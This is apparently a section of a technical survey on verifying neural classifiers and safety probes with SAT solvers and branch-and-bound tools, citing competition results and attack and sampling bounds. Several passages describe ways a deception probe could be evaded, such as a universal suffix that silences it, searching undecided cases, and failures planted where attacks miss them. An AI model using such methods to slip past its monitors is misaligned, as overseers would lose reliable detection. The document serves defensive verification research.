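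The same search finds a counterexample if there is one. The faulty version of the probe, whose third weight is −2, fires when h₃ is off and at least one input is on, so different clauses replace clauses 4 to 9. If the solver again tries x₁ = 1, propagation again makes the probe silent and turns on h₃ and x₂, but this time no clause is violated. The solver returns the assignment x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, h₃ = 1, p = 0, which gives the input that the faulty probe misses.

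Among other refinements, practical solvers usually monitor only two literals in each clause, which lets them ignore most clauses most of the time, and they occasionally restart the search while keeping the clauses they have learned. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) reports on solvers tailored to particular families of formulas. One, for software verification, starts with a quick search for a satisfying assignment. If that fails, it falls back on clause learning, because the quick search can't prove a formula unsatisfiable, just as an attack on a probe can't prove that no counterexample exists.

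### Replaying a refutation

As the solver works, it can write each learned clause to a file. For the toy probe, the file has three lines: ¬x₁, ¬x₂ and the *empty clause*, which contains no literals and so can't be satisfied. An independent checker can verify this file without knowing how the solver found the clauses. For each line, the checker assumes the new clause is false and propagates. If it reaches a conflict, the clause follows from the clauses before it. To check ¬x₁, for example, it turns x₁ on and reaches the conflict in clause 7. The checker never has to guess, so it can be far simpler than the solver.

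Users can accept a solver's answers without trusting the solver, because they can check each answer separately. In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025), language models rewrote parts of a solver to make it faster. The researchers substituted every satisfying assignment back into its formula. For every "unsatisfiable" answer, they required a proof and checked it with a separate program called drat-trim. They rejected any version of the solver that failed either test and report that all the answers they checked passed.

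But the checker only establishes that the formula has no satisfying assignment. It has no access to the network the formula is meant to describe. Suppose whoever encodes the faulty probe adds the clause ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ by mistake. This excludes the one input on which the probe fails, so the formula becomes unsatisfiable. The solver would return a valid refutation and the checker would accept it, even though the probe still fails on that input. According to *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains language models to write formulas for solvers, a basic limit of formal verification is that a solver can check a formal statement but can't determine whether it was the intended one.

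### Encodings that researchers have tried

Narodytska and colleagues applied their encoding to binarized networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had an internal layer of 200 neurons followed by three of 100. For 200 correctly classified images from each of three datasets, they asked whether changing every pixel's grey level by at most ε could change the answer. The formulas contained 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average, and the solver had 300 seconds for each. On digits with photographic backgrounds, where the network was only 70% accurate to begin with, the results were:

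| ε | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 53 | 9 |
| 3 | 20 | 87 | 93 |
| 5 | 3 | 101 | 96 |

On plain digits, the solver decided between 180 and 191 of the 200 queries, taking a little under 80 seconds on average. Although these networks are tiny by present standards, the solver left almost half of the harder queries undecided.

One reason is that a solver can infer little from a neuron with many inputs. *In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neuron whose output y is on when at least two of ¬a, ¬b and c are true. Suppose the solver has set a to on. If y were also set to on, the solver could infer that b is off and c is on. But y usually has no value yet, so the solver can infer nothing and has to keep guessing values.

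They therefore changed the training so that many weights became 0, which removes inputs from the constraints. In a network for plain digits, this cut the number of nonzero weights from 623,000 to 32,000, while accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 96.4%. The formulas for ε = 5 had 63,000 variables on average. Without the change to training, they couldn't solve any queries, mostly because they ran out of memory. With it, the solver decided at least 95% of the queries within 100 seconds in all but one setting.

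They also trained networks to favor neurons whose output stays the same for every permitted input, so that the encoder could replace them with constants. This made solving three to six times faster, but it could also make a network less robust. For one network at ε = 5, attacks succeeded on 43 of 100 images, up from 13.

A *Tsetlin machine* is closer to a Boolean readout from the start. It learns patterns such as "contains *truly* but not *depressive*, *long* or *worst*", and each matching pattern votes for or against a label. *Verifying Properties of Tsetlin Machines* (Przybysz, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2023) gives each pattern a variable and uses sequential counters to compare the votes. To allow up to k bit flips in an input, it adds a variable for each bit to record whether that bit is flipped, and another counter to limit the number of flips.

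They trained one machine for each digit and checked each one separately, so each claim was about a yes-or-no classifier, much like a probe. With one flip allowed, the solver decided all 200 test cases and proved between 171 and 184 of them robust. With five flips, it decided 124 cases for the smallest model, which had 500 patterns, and found a counterexample in every one. For the largest model, which had 2,000 patterns, it decided none within 300 seconds, although the extra patterns had raised test accuracy only from 97.41% to 98.25%.

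Networks made of logic gates don't need the counters. If each gate has two inputs, a thousand gates take at most 4,000 clauses, compared with about 20,000 for the single "50 of 100" neuron. Kresse and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, encoded such networks to check global robustness and fairness. On five datasets, they found that the networks were well suited to verification and still predicted well.

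Both of these properties concern pairs of inputs, so the formula contains two copies of the network. As we saw in the previous section, a classifier that uses both labels can't be globally robust over all strings of bits, so a proof must be limited to certain pairs. A typical fairness claim already has such a limit, because it compares only people who differ in a protected attribute such as sex. A classifier can satisfy that claim and still give different labels to people who differ in other ways.

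### Proofs that keep up with the solver

A refutation is only useful to a sceptic if a checker can check it in a reasonable time. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by leaving each neuron as a cardinality constraint instead of breaking it into clauses. The solver tracks how many of each neuron's literals are true and how many are undecided, which is enough to detect when the neuron forces a value or causes a conflict.

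In the toy probe, for instance, the single constraint "p is true exactly when at least two of x₁, x₂ and ¬h₃ are true" replaces clauses 4 to 9. If p is off and x₁ is on, neither of the other two literals can be true, so x₂ must be off and h₃ must be on. The solver writes an ordinary clause only when it needs one to explain a conflict, and it records which neuron the clause came from. Yang and colleagues extended the proof format to allow such steps and built a checker whose own correctness they proved, down to its machine code. (Their early attempts to check proofs also exposed a bug in the solver.)

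They tested the system on 960 robustness queries about binarized networks, of which 125 are unsatisfiable and so need a proof. Each tool had 500 seconds per query.

| Solver | How it represents a neuron | Solved | Solved, with the proof checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat | linear inequalities over bits | 123 | 67 |
| Yang and colleagues' solver | cardinality constraint | 125 | 124 |

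RoundingSat solved nearly every query, but its checker finished only 67 of the proofs within the time limit. So someone who needs a checked proof would do better with CaDiCaL, even though it solved far fewer queries.

The paper reports that the new system fully certifies 99% of "qualitative" queries and the best alternative 62%. These percentages are shares of the 125 unsatisfiable queries (124 and 77). The paper's figures for counting how many counterexamples exist, 86% against 4%, cover all 960 queries.

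### What binarization loses

The networks in these studies work with bits by design. A language model's activations are real numbers in theory, but a computer stores them as bits, so in principle we could write the exact calculation as a Boolean formula. That would take hundreds of gates for a single multiplication, and a large language model carries out billions of multiplications for every token. It is more practical to *binarize* the activations, for example by keeping only the sign of each entry. The proof then applies only to the binarized version, which may behave differently from the original.

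Suppose a probe fires when h₁ + h₂ + h₃ ≥ 0, and we replace each entry by its sign, +1 or −1. The binarized probe fires when at least two entries are positive. For the activation (3, −1, −1), the original score is 1, so the original probe fires, but the binarized score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the binarized probe does not. For (−3, 1, 1), only the binarized probe fires. A proof about one probe therefore does not establish what the other does at these points.

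To transfer a proof from the binarized probe to the original, we also have to prove that the two agree, though partial agreement may be enough. If we've shown that the binarized probe fires throughout a domain D, we only need to show that wherever it fires in D, the original does too. One way is to bound the difference between their scores. If the scores never differ by more than e in D, and the binarized score is always at least t + e there, then the original score is always at least the threshold t in D.

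Often e is too large for this to work. In the example, if entries can range from −3 to 3, each can be up to 2 away from its sign, so e is 6. But the binarized score can never exceed 3, so it can't reach the required margin.

A SAT solver can check directly whether two objects agree when both consist of bits. The formula in Narodytska and colleagues' 2018 paper requires two networks to have the same input but different outputs, so the networks are equivalent if the formula is unsatisfiable. Przybysz and colleagues ran this kind of test on two Tsetlin machines that they had trained with the same settings to classify film reviews. Both machines were right on 82.53% of the test set, but the solver showed that they weren't equivalent. They disagreed on only one of 100 test reviews.

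So close agreement on test data can't replace a proof of agreement, and this applies to surrogates too. *BlockCert* (2025) builds a simpler surrogate for each block of a transformer and certifies how closely the two match on a recorded set of prompts. Anyone can recheck the certificate automatically, which makes it better evidence than a reported accuracy. But a proof about the surrogate on a prompt outside that set doesn't carry over to the original block.

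Binarization can also change what counts as a small perturbation. Przybysz and colleagues converted grey images to black and white before passing them to the Tsetlin machine, using a threshold that adapts to the surrounding pixels. Changing one grey pixel can therefore shift its neighbours' thresholds and flip several bits, so a proof that covers one flipped bit doesn't cover every change to one grey pixel. Narodytska and colleagues avoided this problem by making binarization the first step of the network, so that their formulas covered changes to the grey levels.

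A probe's user can do the same by deploying the binarized probe. Every real activation turns into some string of bits, so a proof about all bit strings covers every activation the model could produce. Claims about a ball of radius ε also translate exactly into claims about bits if we measure distance by the largest change in any entry. Entries further than ε from their cut-off can't change their bit, and the others can change freely. For example, with signs as the bits and ε = 0.5, only the second bit of (3, −0.2, −1) can flip. The proof then applies to the probe that is actually running. The drawback of binarization is lost accuracy, which the user can measure.

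### Probes on language models

There appears to be no published SAT proof about a probe on a language model's activations. The closest work is about circuits. Somani used solvers to check whether a circuit makes the same decision as a reference program, whether each of its connections is necessary, and whether irrelevant changes to the input leave the decision unchanged. He also tried installing a symbolic program as the circuit's attention mechanism, so that the mechanism to be verified is simple by construction. Hadad and colleagues also prove properties of circuits.

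This gap is not very surprising, because a linear probe over all bit strings doesn't need a solver, and a proof limited to reachable activations has to account for the layers below the probe, which in a language model are far larger than any network in the studies above. SAT solvers seem best suited to cases between these extremes, such as a nonlinear readout over a few hundred binarized features. Yang and colleagues hope to extend their method to large binarized vision and language models, whose activations would already be bits. A proof that includes a language model of the kind in general use has to handle real arithmetic.

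## Verifying real-valued networks, and what it costs

Most verification tools for real-valued networks rely on the fact that a ReLU unit is linear in each of its two states. If the unit's weighted sum z is positive, the unit is *active* and outputs z. Otherwise it is *inactive* and outputs 0. So if we know which units are active, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, and we can find a probe's highest possible score by *linear programming*, a fast standard method for maximising a linear expression under linear constraints. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, so a verifier usually can't check them one at a time.

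### Bounding, then splitting

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to verify by hand. The inputs are x₁, between −1 and 1, and x₂, between −2 and 2. There are two ReLU units:

z₁ = −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, h₁ = max(z₁, 0)

z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, h₂ = max(z₂, 0)

The output is s = −h₁ + h₂ − 1, which has the form of a linear probe's score. Suppose the probe fires when s reaches 0, and we want to prove that it never fires. (Duong and colleagues prove the slightly weaker claim that s is never above 0.)

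*Bound propagation* carries guaranteed limits forward through the network, layer by layer. The simplest version records an interval for each quantity. Here z₁ lies between −0.5 and 2.5, and z₂ between −4 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2.5, and h₂ between 0 and 2. Within these intervals, the score is highest when h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 2, which gives s ≤ 1. This bound is too loose because the intervals don't capture how h₁ and h₂ depend on each other. h₂ can only be 2 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and at that point h₁ is 1.5, not 0.

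We can keep some of that connection by bounding each unit with a straight line instead of a constant. Since z₂ lies between −4 and 2, h₂ is never above the line that joins its values at those two ends, so h₂ ≤ (z₂ + 4)/3. From below, h₁ ≥ αz₁ holds for any slope α between 0 and 1. With a slope of 2/3, x₂ cancels out:

s ≤ −(2/3)z₁ + (z₂ + 4)/3 − 1 = (2/3)(x₁ − 1) ≤ 0

A slope of 1 gives only s ≤ 1/6, and a slope of 0 gives s ≤ 1 again. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the main verification competition in 2025 and 2026, uses gradients to search for good slopes. But even the best slope here, 2/3, doesn't rule out a score of exactly 0, at which the probe fires.

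Splitting the second unit into its two cases completes the proof:

- If the unit is inactive, h₂ is 0, so s = −h₁ − 1, which is at most −1.
- If it is active, x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. Since x₁ can't exceed 1, x₂ can't be negative, and z₁ is therefore at least 0.5. So the first unit is active too, and s = −z₁ + z₂ − 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5.

*Branch and bound* can check a claim such as "the probe never fires" on larger networks. The verifier computes bounds, and if they don't settle the claim, it picks a unit that could be either active or inactive and bounds each case separately. It drops the cases it has proved and keeps splitting the others until it has proved them all, found a counterexample, or run out of time. A unit that stays active, or stays inactive, throughout the domain never needs splitting, so the running time depends heavily on how many units can change state.

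Transformers are harder to verify because their attention mechanism uses softmax, which is curved rather than piecewise linear. A tool can bound the curve with straight lines and split its range to tighten the bounds, but each half is still curved, so splitting doesn't end in a linear program as it does with ReLU.

### How NeuralSAT learns from failed branches

Ordinary branch and bound may find the same contradiction many times in different branches. A SAT solver avoids this by learning clauses, and Duong and colleagues wanted a network verifier to do the same. Two early tools, Planet and Reluplex, already combined SAT-style search with arithmetic. But to avoid an explosion of cases, they left the arithmetic part of the solver to decide whether each neuron was active or inactive. According to Duong and colleagues, this lost much of the benefit of clause learning.

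Their tool, NeuralSAT, has a Boolean variable for each ReLU unit, which is true when the unit is active. A SAT-style search guesses the values of these variables, and bound propagation and linear programming check each guess. On the example above, NeuralSAT proceeds like this:

1. With no guesses, the bound is s ≤ 1, so a failure is still possible.
2. It guesses that the second unit is inactive. The bound falls to −1, which rules out a failure. NeuralSAT learns the clause "the second unit is active" and withdraws the guess.
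3. The learned clause makes the second unit active. The new bounds are s ≤ 0.5 and z₁ ≥ 0.5, so NeuralSAT infers that the first unit is active as well.
4. With both units active, no permitted input produces a failure. There are no guesses left to withdraw, so the answer is "unsatisfiable" and the claim is proved.

In such a small network, the learned clause only sends the search to the other branch. In a large one, it can rule out many branches at once, as in an ordinary SAT solver. NeuralSAT can also abandon an unproductive search and restart with the clauses it has learned. Duong and colleagues report that clause learning and restarts together increased the number of verified problems by 53% on one difficult benchmark. However, NeuralSAT came second in the 2025 competition and fourth in 2026, so clause learning seems useful but not decisive.

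### What the hardness result implies

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, credits the original results to Katz and colleagues and to Sälzer and Lange, and gives a construction that shows why the problem is hard.

For any Boolean formula with m clauses of three literals each, Wurm builds a ReLU network with one real-valued input per variable. For each variable, two units compute a truth value that is 0 for inputs up to ½, rises steadily to 1 at an input of 1, and stays there. Two more compute the mirror image of this function for the variable's negation. For each clause, another two units add the values of its three literals and cap the total at 1. The output unit adds up the clauses, so if the inputs are bits, the output is the number of clauses they satisfy. Wurm proves that inputs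 between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the bit string they round to. The output can therefore reach m exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below m could also decide quickly whether any such formula is satisfiable.

This implies that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network, unless Boolean satisfiability is much easier than computer scientists believe. Particular networks may still be easy to verify. The best-known benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has 300 ReLU units, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of states. Verification times originally ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, three tools settled all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds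 each.

The theorem also doesn't apply to incomplete methods. Interval propagation, for example, takes little more computation than running the network, but it often returns "unknown".

Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian which suggests that the hard cases don't depend on finely tuned weights. Under a standard assumption about NP, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average, even if every weight and bias receives a small random disturbance. The result doesn't show how often training produces a hard network.

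How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it is written, not just on the function it computes. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to compute exactly the same function with more units that can change state, which makes the same property harder to prove.

### The cost depends on the question

Wurm classifies several other properties, some of which are much harder to verify than robustness. In the table, "co-NP-complete" means that finding a violation is as hard as Boolean satisfiability.

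| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does the output stay within given limits for every permitted input? | co-NP-complete for ReLU networks |
| Does increasing an input never lower the output? | co-NP-complete for ReLU networks |
| Is there a trigger, built from a finite alphabet, that works on every input in question? | One level higher (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) for ReLU networks |
| Can small errors in the weights produce a forbidden output? | ∃ℝ-complete, even for networks without ReLU units |

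The first two questions are whether a single bad case exists, where a case for the second question is a pair of inputs. The trigger question is whether some single trigger makes the attack succeed on every input, so even checking one proposed trigger can be as hard as an ordinary robustness query. Wurm shows that a modest number of such queries can't replace the search over triggers unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

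A question about a probe can have the same form, such as whether a single suffix silences a deception probe on every deceptive prompt. It may be easier to try to prove the stronger claim that no suffix silences the probe on even one deceptive prompt. This claim has only one layer, since a counterexample is a single suffix and prompt. If it's true, no universal suffix exists, but if it's false, the original question remains open.

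The question about weights is hard for a different reason, which is that unknown weights multiply other unknowns. When the weights are fixed, every unknown is multiplied by a known number, so the problem is linear once the states of the units are fixed. When the weights can vary, the problem is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It is hard even for networks whose units simply output their weighted sums, although all the verification problems researchers had previously classified are easy for those networks. Extending a proof about a model's exact weights to all nearby weights can therefore take much more computation.

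### What the competition shows

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, is the best evidence of what verifiers can do in practice. In 2026, its regular track had 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 queries about 467 networks. Thirteen tools took part, on cloud machines of equal cost. Each benchmark's proposer set the time limit for each query, and the total for a benchmark was normally at most six hours.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 of the properties (58.8%) and refuted 1,182 (35.0%). It failed to solve the other 209 (6.2%) and gave a wrong answer on one of them. The developers of the runner-up, Vibecheck, wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. It solved 3,108 properties, compared with the winner's 3,164.

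The benchmarks differ enormously. These are α,β-CROWN's results on six of them:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit per query | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence embeddings) | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ViT (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
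| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 (images) | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 queries in 2025, proving 1,493 and refuting 1,082. The regular track had only 16 benchmarks that year, so the higher count in 2026 isn't evidence of progress. The overall success rate also depends on the mix of benchmarks. The 1,080 safeNLP queries make up almost a third of the 2026 total, and without them α,β-CROWN's rate falls from 93.8% to 90.9%.

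Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but succeeded on only 61.5% of the queries about two tiny transformers. One reason is that some of the VGG-16 queries allow only a single pixel to change. Another is that the transformer benchmark excludes queries that simple bounds could prove and those for which an attack found a counterexample, which leaves the harder cases.

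Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. I would not rely much on this result yet, because a false proof is unlikely to be caught on a benchmark with hardly any known counterexamples.

The safeNLP benchmark is the closest to a probe. A language model turns each sentence into an embedding, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies the sentence from 30 numbers derived from that embedding. The domain is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a sentence and its paraphrases, and the property is that every point in the box gets the right label. α,β-CROWN settled every query and found counterexamples for 61% of them. Some of these may be spurious, because they did not have to be embeddings of real sentences.

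This benchmark also shows how much splitting can contribute. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, entered a deliberately simple tool that runs one attack and then propagates bounds without splitting. The attack found counterexamples to all 662 false properties, but the bounds proved only 161 of the 418 true ones.

### How far away language models are

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. That is about 1,300 times as many as VGG-16 and more than two million times as many as the larger of the two competition transformers. The biggest current models are probably larger, though their developers often don't publish parameter counts.

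The competition transformers differ from language models in size, design and input. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. They classify small images, and each query allows every pixel value to change by at most 1/255 of its range. A claim about a probe on a language model typically concerns a set of prompts, and even the smallest change to a prompt can move its embedding a long way. Researchers are working on larger models, and Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, on verifying large GPT models. But no benchmark in the 2026 competition involves anything close to a whole language model of the kind people use.

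### What people give up to get a proof

When verification takes too much computation, researchers most often shrink the domain. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether an image classifier's answer stays the same when the camera moves slightly, sometimes by only a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 queries, but they cover much smaller movements than a robot's camera makes.

Another option is to start at a later layer. If a probe reads layer 20, we could take a ball of activations at layer 18 as the domain and verify only the two layers in between. SafeNLP goes further and leaves out the whole language model. Such a proof covers a prompt only if the prompt's activation lies in the domain, and showing that may require analysing the skipped layers.

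We could also try to prove a weaker property. In the worked example, intervals alone were enough to prove that the score never exceeds 1, so a threshold of 1.5 would have required no splitting. The competition's object-detection benchmark requires only that at least one of the network's bounding boxes still identifies the object, and α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 images. For a probe, the equivalent might be to guarantee that the score stays above some low value instead of above the alarm threshold. Whether that is useful depends on what the operator does with low scores.

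Changing the network can help too, as Somani found when he removed the normalisation step from his small language model. Researchers can also train a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this often lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe two such networks, built to withstand changes of 8/255 in each pixel value, that classified only about 57% of ordinary images correctly on a task with ten classes. The proof also covers only the redesigned network, which may not be the one people use.

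If none of these compromises is acceptable, the remaining option is to report "unknown", which I think is often the best choice. A proof over a domain too small to matter sounds more reassuring than a timeout on the original question, but the user may learn less about the probe from it.

### Counting the timeouts

Leaving timeouts out of the denominator can make a verifier's success rate look much better. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries. Those queries alone would take about 35 days if run one after another.

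Two of the networks differ mainly in width. Both classify small colour images, and the claim is that no change of up to 2/255 in each pixel value produces a wrong label:

| Network | Proved, out of all images | Timed out | Proved, out of decided images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.0% | 6.6% | 70.7% |
| Wide | 60.3% | 14.3% | 70.4% |

If we leave out the timeouts, the networks look almost equally robust. If we include them, the share of images proved robust is nearly six percentage points lower for the wide network. Either network could still be the more robust, because the undecided images may or may not be robust. The true share is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one.

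Leaving out timeouts means assuming that the undecided cases resemble the decided ones. There is little reason to believe this, since verifiers tend to time out on cases where the bounds are loose or the boundary is close. Leaving them out can also understate the share of properties that hold. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of 45 queries and proved none. The failure rate among decided queries is therefore 100%, although the other nine properties may still be true.

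It makes sense to report how many of a probe's cases were proved, refuted and undecided, along with the time limit. Someone trying to evade the probe can search the undecided cases for a failure, and can spend more than 1,000 seconds doing so.

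## What attacks and sampling establish

When a verifier runs out of time, a researcher can still attack the probe or test it on a random sample. Both methods work on networks far too large for a proof, because they only require running the network and, for most attacks, computing its gradients. But a failed attack doesn't prove the claim, and a random sample with no failures only gives a statistical upper bound on the failure rate.

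### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack on ordinary classifiers is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). Suppose someone claims that a score s never rises above some limit in a domain D. The attacker picks a starting point in D and computes the gradient of s, which gives the effect on the score of a small change in each input. They then take a step that should raise the score. If the step leaves D, they move back to the nearest point inside it, which is the "projection". Then they repeat the process:

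new x = Proj(x + α · sign(∇s(x)))

Here α is the step size, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, 0 or −1. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) contrasts PGD with the older fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of fixed length and so leaves much of the domain unexplored.

The two-input network from the previous section shows how PGD can succeed or fail. Its score is s = −h₁ + h₂ − 1, where h₁ = max(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, 0) and h₂ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0). The domain allows x₁ from −1 to 1 and x₂ from −2 to 2. Take the claim that the score never rises above −0.6. It is false, because the score at (1, 2) is −0.5. These are two runs of PGD with a step size of 0.5:

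| Steps taken | Run A | Score | Run B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | −1 | (0, 0) | −2 |
| 1 | (1, 1.5) | −0.75 | (0.5, −0.5) | −1.5 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | −0.5 | (1, −1) | −1 |

In run A, each step would push x₁ up to 1.5, but the projection returns it to 1. The attack produces a counterexample after two steps. Run B stops at a point where both units output 0 and no small move raises the score. Someone who tried only run B would report that the attack had failed, so attackers usually repeat PGD from many random starting points.

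Rounding errors can leave it unclear whether an attack has succeeded. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore prove a property while another "refuted" it, with both answers accepted. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to lie exactly within the domain. If the output satisfies the failure condition only to within 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers don't count the result against another tool's proof.

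### Failures that attacks miss

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a network can look robust because the attack is too weak, the optimisation is poorly conditioned, or the network's gradients are masked, meaning they give the attacker little useful direction. The flat region in run B is a simple example of uninformative gradients.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) measured how the success of PGD depends on the distance from an image to its nearest failure. PGD with one random starting point did very well when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε, the largest change allowed. The paper pointed out that someone could therefore make a vulnerable network look robust by training it so that its failures lie near the edge of the permitted region.

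Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, did much the same thing on purpose to test verifiers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify ten planted points each, nearly as far from the original input as the claim allowed, while classifying other nearby points correctly. They then searched for failures with PGD, using 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a collection of other attacks. They found no failure in 206 of the 260 cases, and none around 260 ordinary inputs without a planted failure, so the attack results didn't distinguish these 206 cases from the ordinary inputs.

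The inputs had at most 75 numbers, far fewer than the activations of a language model. But the failures occupied very small regions. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, moving a planted point by less than 0.001 on average was enough to restore the right answer, although the claims allowed changes of 0.5 and 0.2. Failures may be easier to find in networks trained in the usual way, so we can't infer from this experiment how often a failed attack is misleading in practice.

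The benchmark also exposed errors in verifiers. Three of the four tools tested, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, declared some of the false claims proved. These two shared a software library that gave wrong bounds for certain averaging layers, so their agreement was not independent evidence. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. VNN-COMP adopted a version of the benchmark, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* notes that every query in that year's version had a counterexample, so any reported proof probably indicated a bug.

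### Bounding the robust radius from both sides

The *robust radius* of an input is the distance to the nearest failure. If an attack finds a failure at distance 0.3, the robust radius is at most 0.3. If a verifier proves there is no failure within distance 0.1, the radius is at least 0.1. For a linear probe on a ball of activations, the two bounds are equal, because the formula for the certified radius also gives the worst change. For most networks, the bounds differ.

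Two older experiments on handwritten digits give an idea of the gap's size. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used a verifier to find the nearest failures of a small model and reported that a gradient attack came within 12% of the minimum distance. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), the radii that a linear bounding method could certify were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances at which the PGD attack succeeded. That comparison used ten images and included both normally trained networks and networks trained to resist attacks. If the attacks came as close to the minimum as in the 2017 experiment, loose proofs caused most of the gap. Verifiers have since become better at closing the gap by splitting the problem into cases.

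Attacks and proofs also bound *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes an attack's result as an upper bound on this share, and stronger attacks can only lower that bound. In the previous section's range for Kaulen's standard network, the upper end comes from counterexamples and the lower end from proofs.

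Some published radii are estimates that are neither upper nor lower bounds. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) lists three main ways to get a lower bound: formal verification, randomised smoothing, and networks designed so that their outputs can't change faster than a known rate, L. Dividing the score's margin by L gives a safe distance, just as dividing by ‖w‖∗ does for a linear probe. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) applied this formula to ordinary networks but estimated L statistically. If the estimate misses the place where the score changes fastest, the radius is too large, and a failure may lie inside it.

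### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a probe fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in use. The probability that n independent draws from those inputs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rates that a clean sample makes implausible, we set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n draws without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996). For 3,000 draws, the bound is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than that, a sample with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. The 99% bound is about 4.6/n. A single failure among the 3,000 draws raises the 95% bound to about 0.16%.

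The draws have to be independent, so 3,000 prompts written from 30 templates may provide much less evidence than 3,000 unrelated ones. The draws also have to come from the right distribution. If one prompt in 10,000 leads to a deceptive answer, a deception probe that never fires is wrong only 0.01% of the time, and a sample of 3,000 ordinary prompts has a 74% chance of containing no deceptive cases. A tester has to sample from deceptive cases to learn how often the probe misses deception.

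Even when testers draw from the right distribution, they can easily miss an isolated failure. Consider a probe whose input is a string of 20 bits and which fails on exactly one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible strings. The probability that 10,000 uniform draws include that string is

1 − (1 − 1/1,048,576)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95%

A tester would need about 3.1 million random draws for a 95% chance of finding the failure. Testing every string once would be certain to find it and would take only a third as many tests, because random draws repeat strings. A SAT solver might find it even faster. The clean sample of 10,000 still correctly bounds the failure rate at 0.03%, since the true rate is about 0.0001%.

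### Counting failures with a solver

*Model counting* is the problem of counting the points in a finite domain that violate a property. Dividing that count by the size of the domain gives the failure rate under uniform sampling. *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (Baluta, 2023) describes NPAQ, a counting tool for binarized networks.

An encoding that correctly answers a yes-or-no query may still give the wrong count. If the formula contains an auxiliary variable that can be true or false without affecting the answer, each failing input appears in two satisfying assignments, and a naive counter reports twice as many failures as there are. NPAQ therefore uses an encoding designed to preserve the count, and counts solutions only over the variables of interest.

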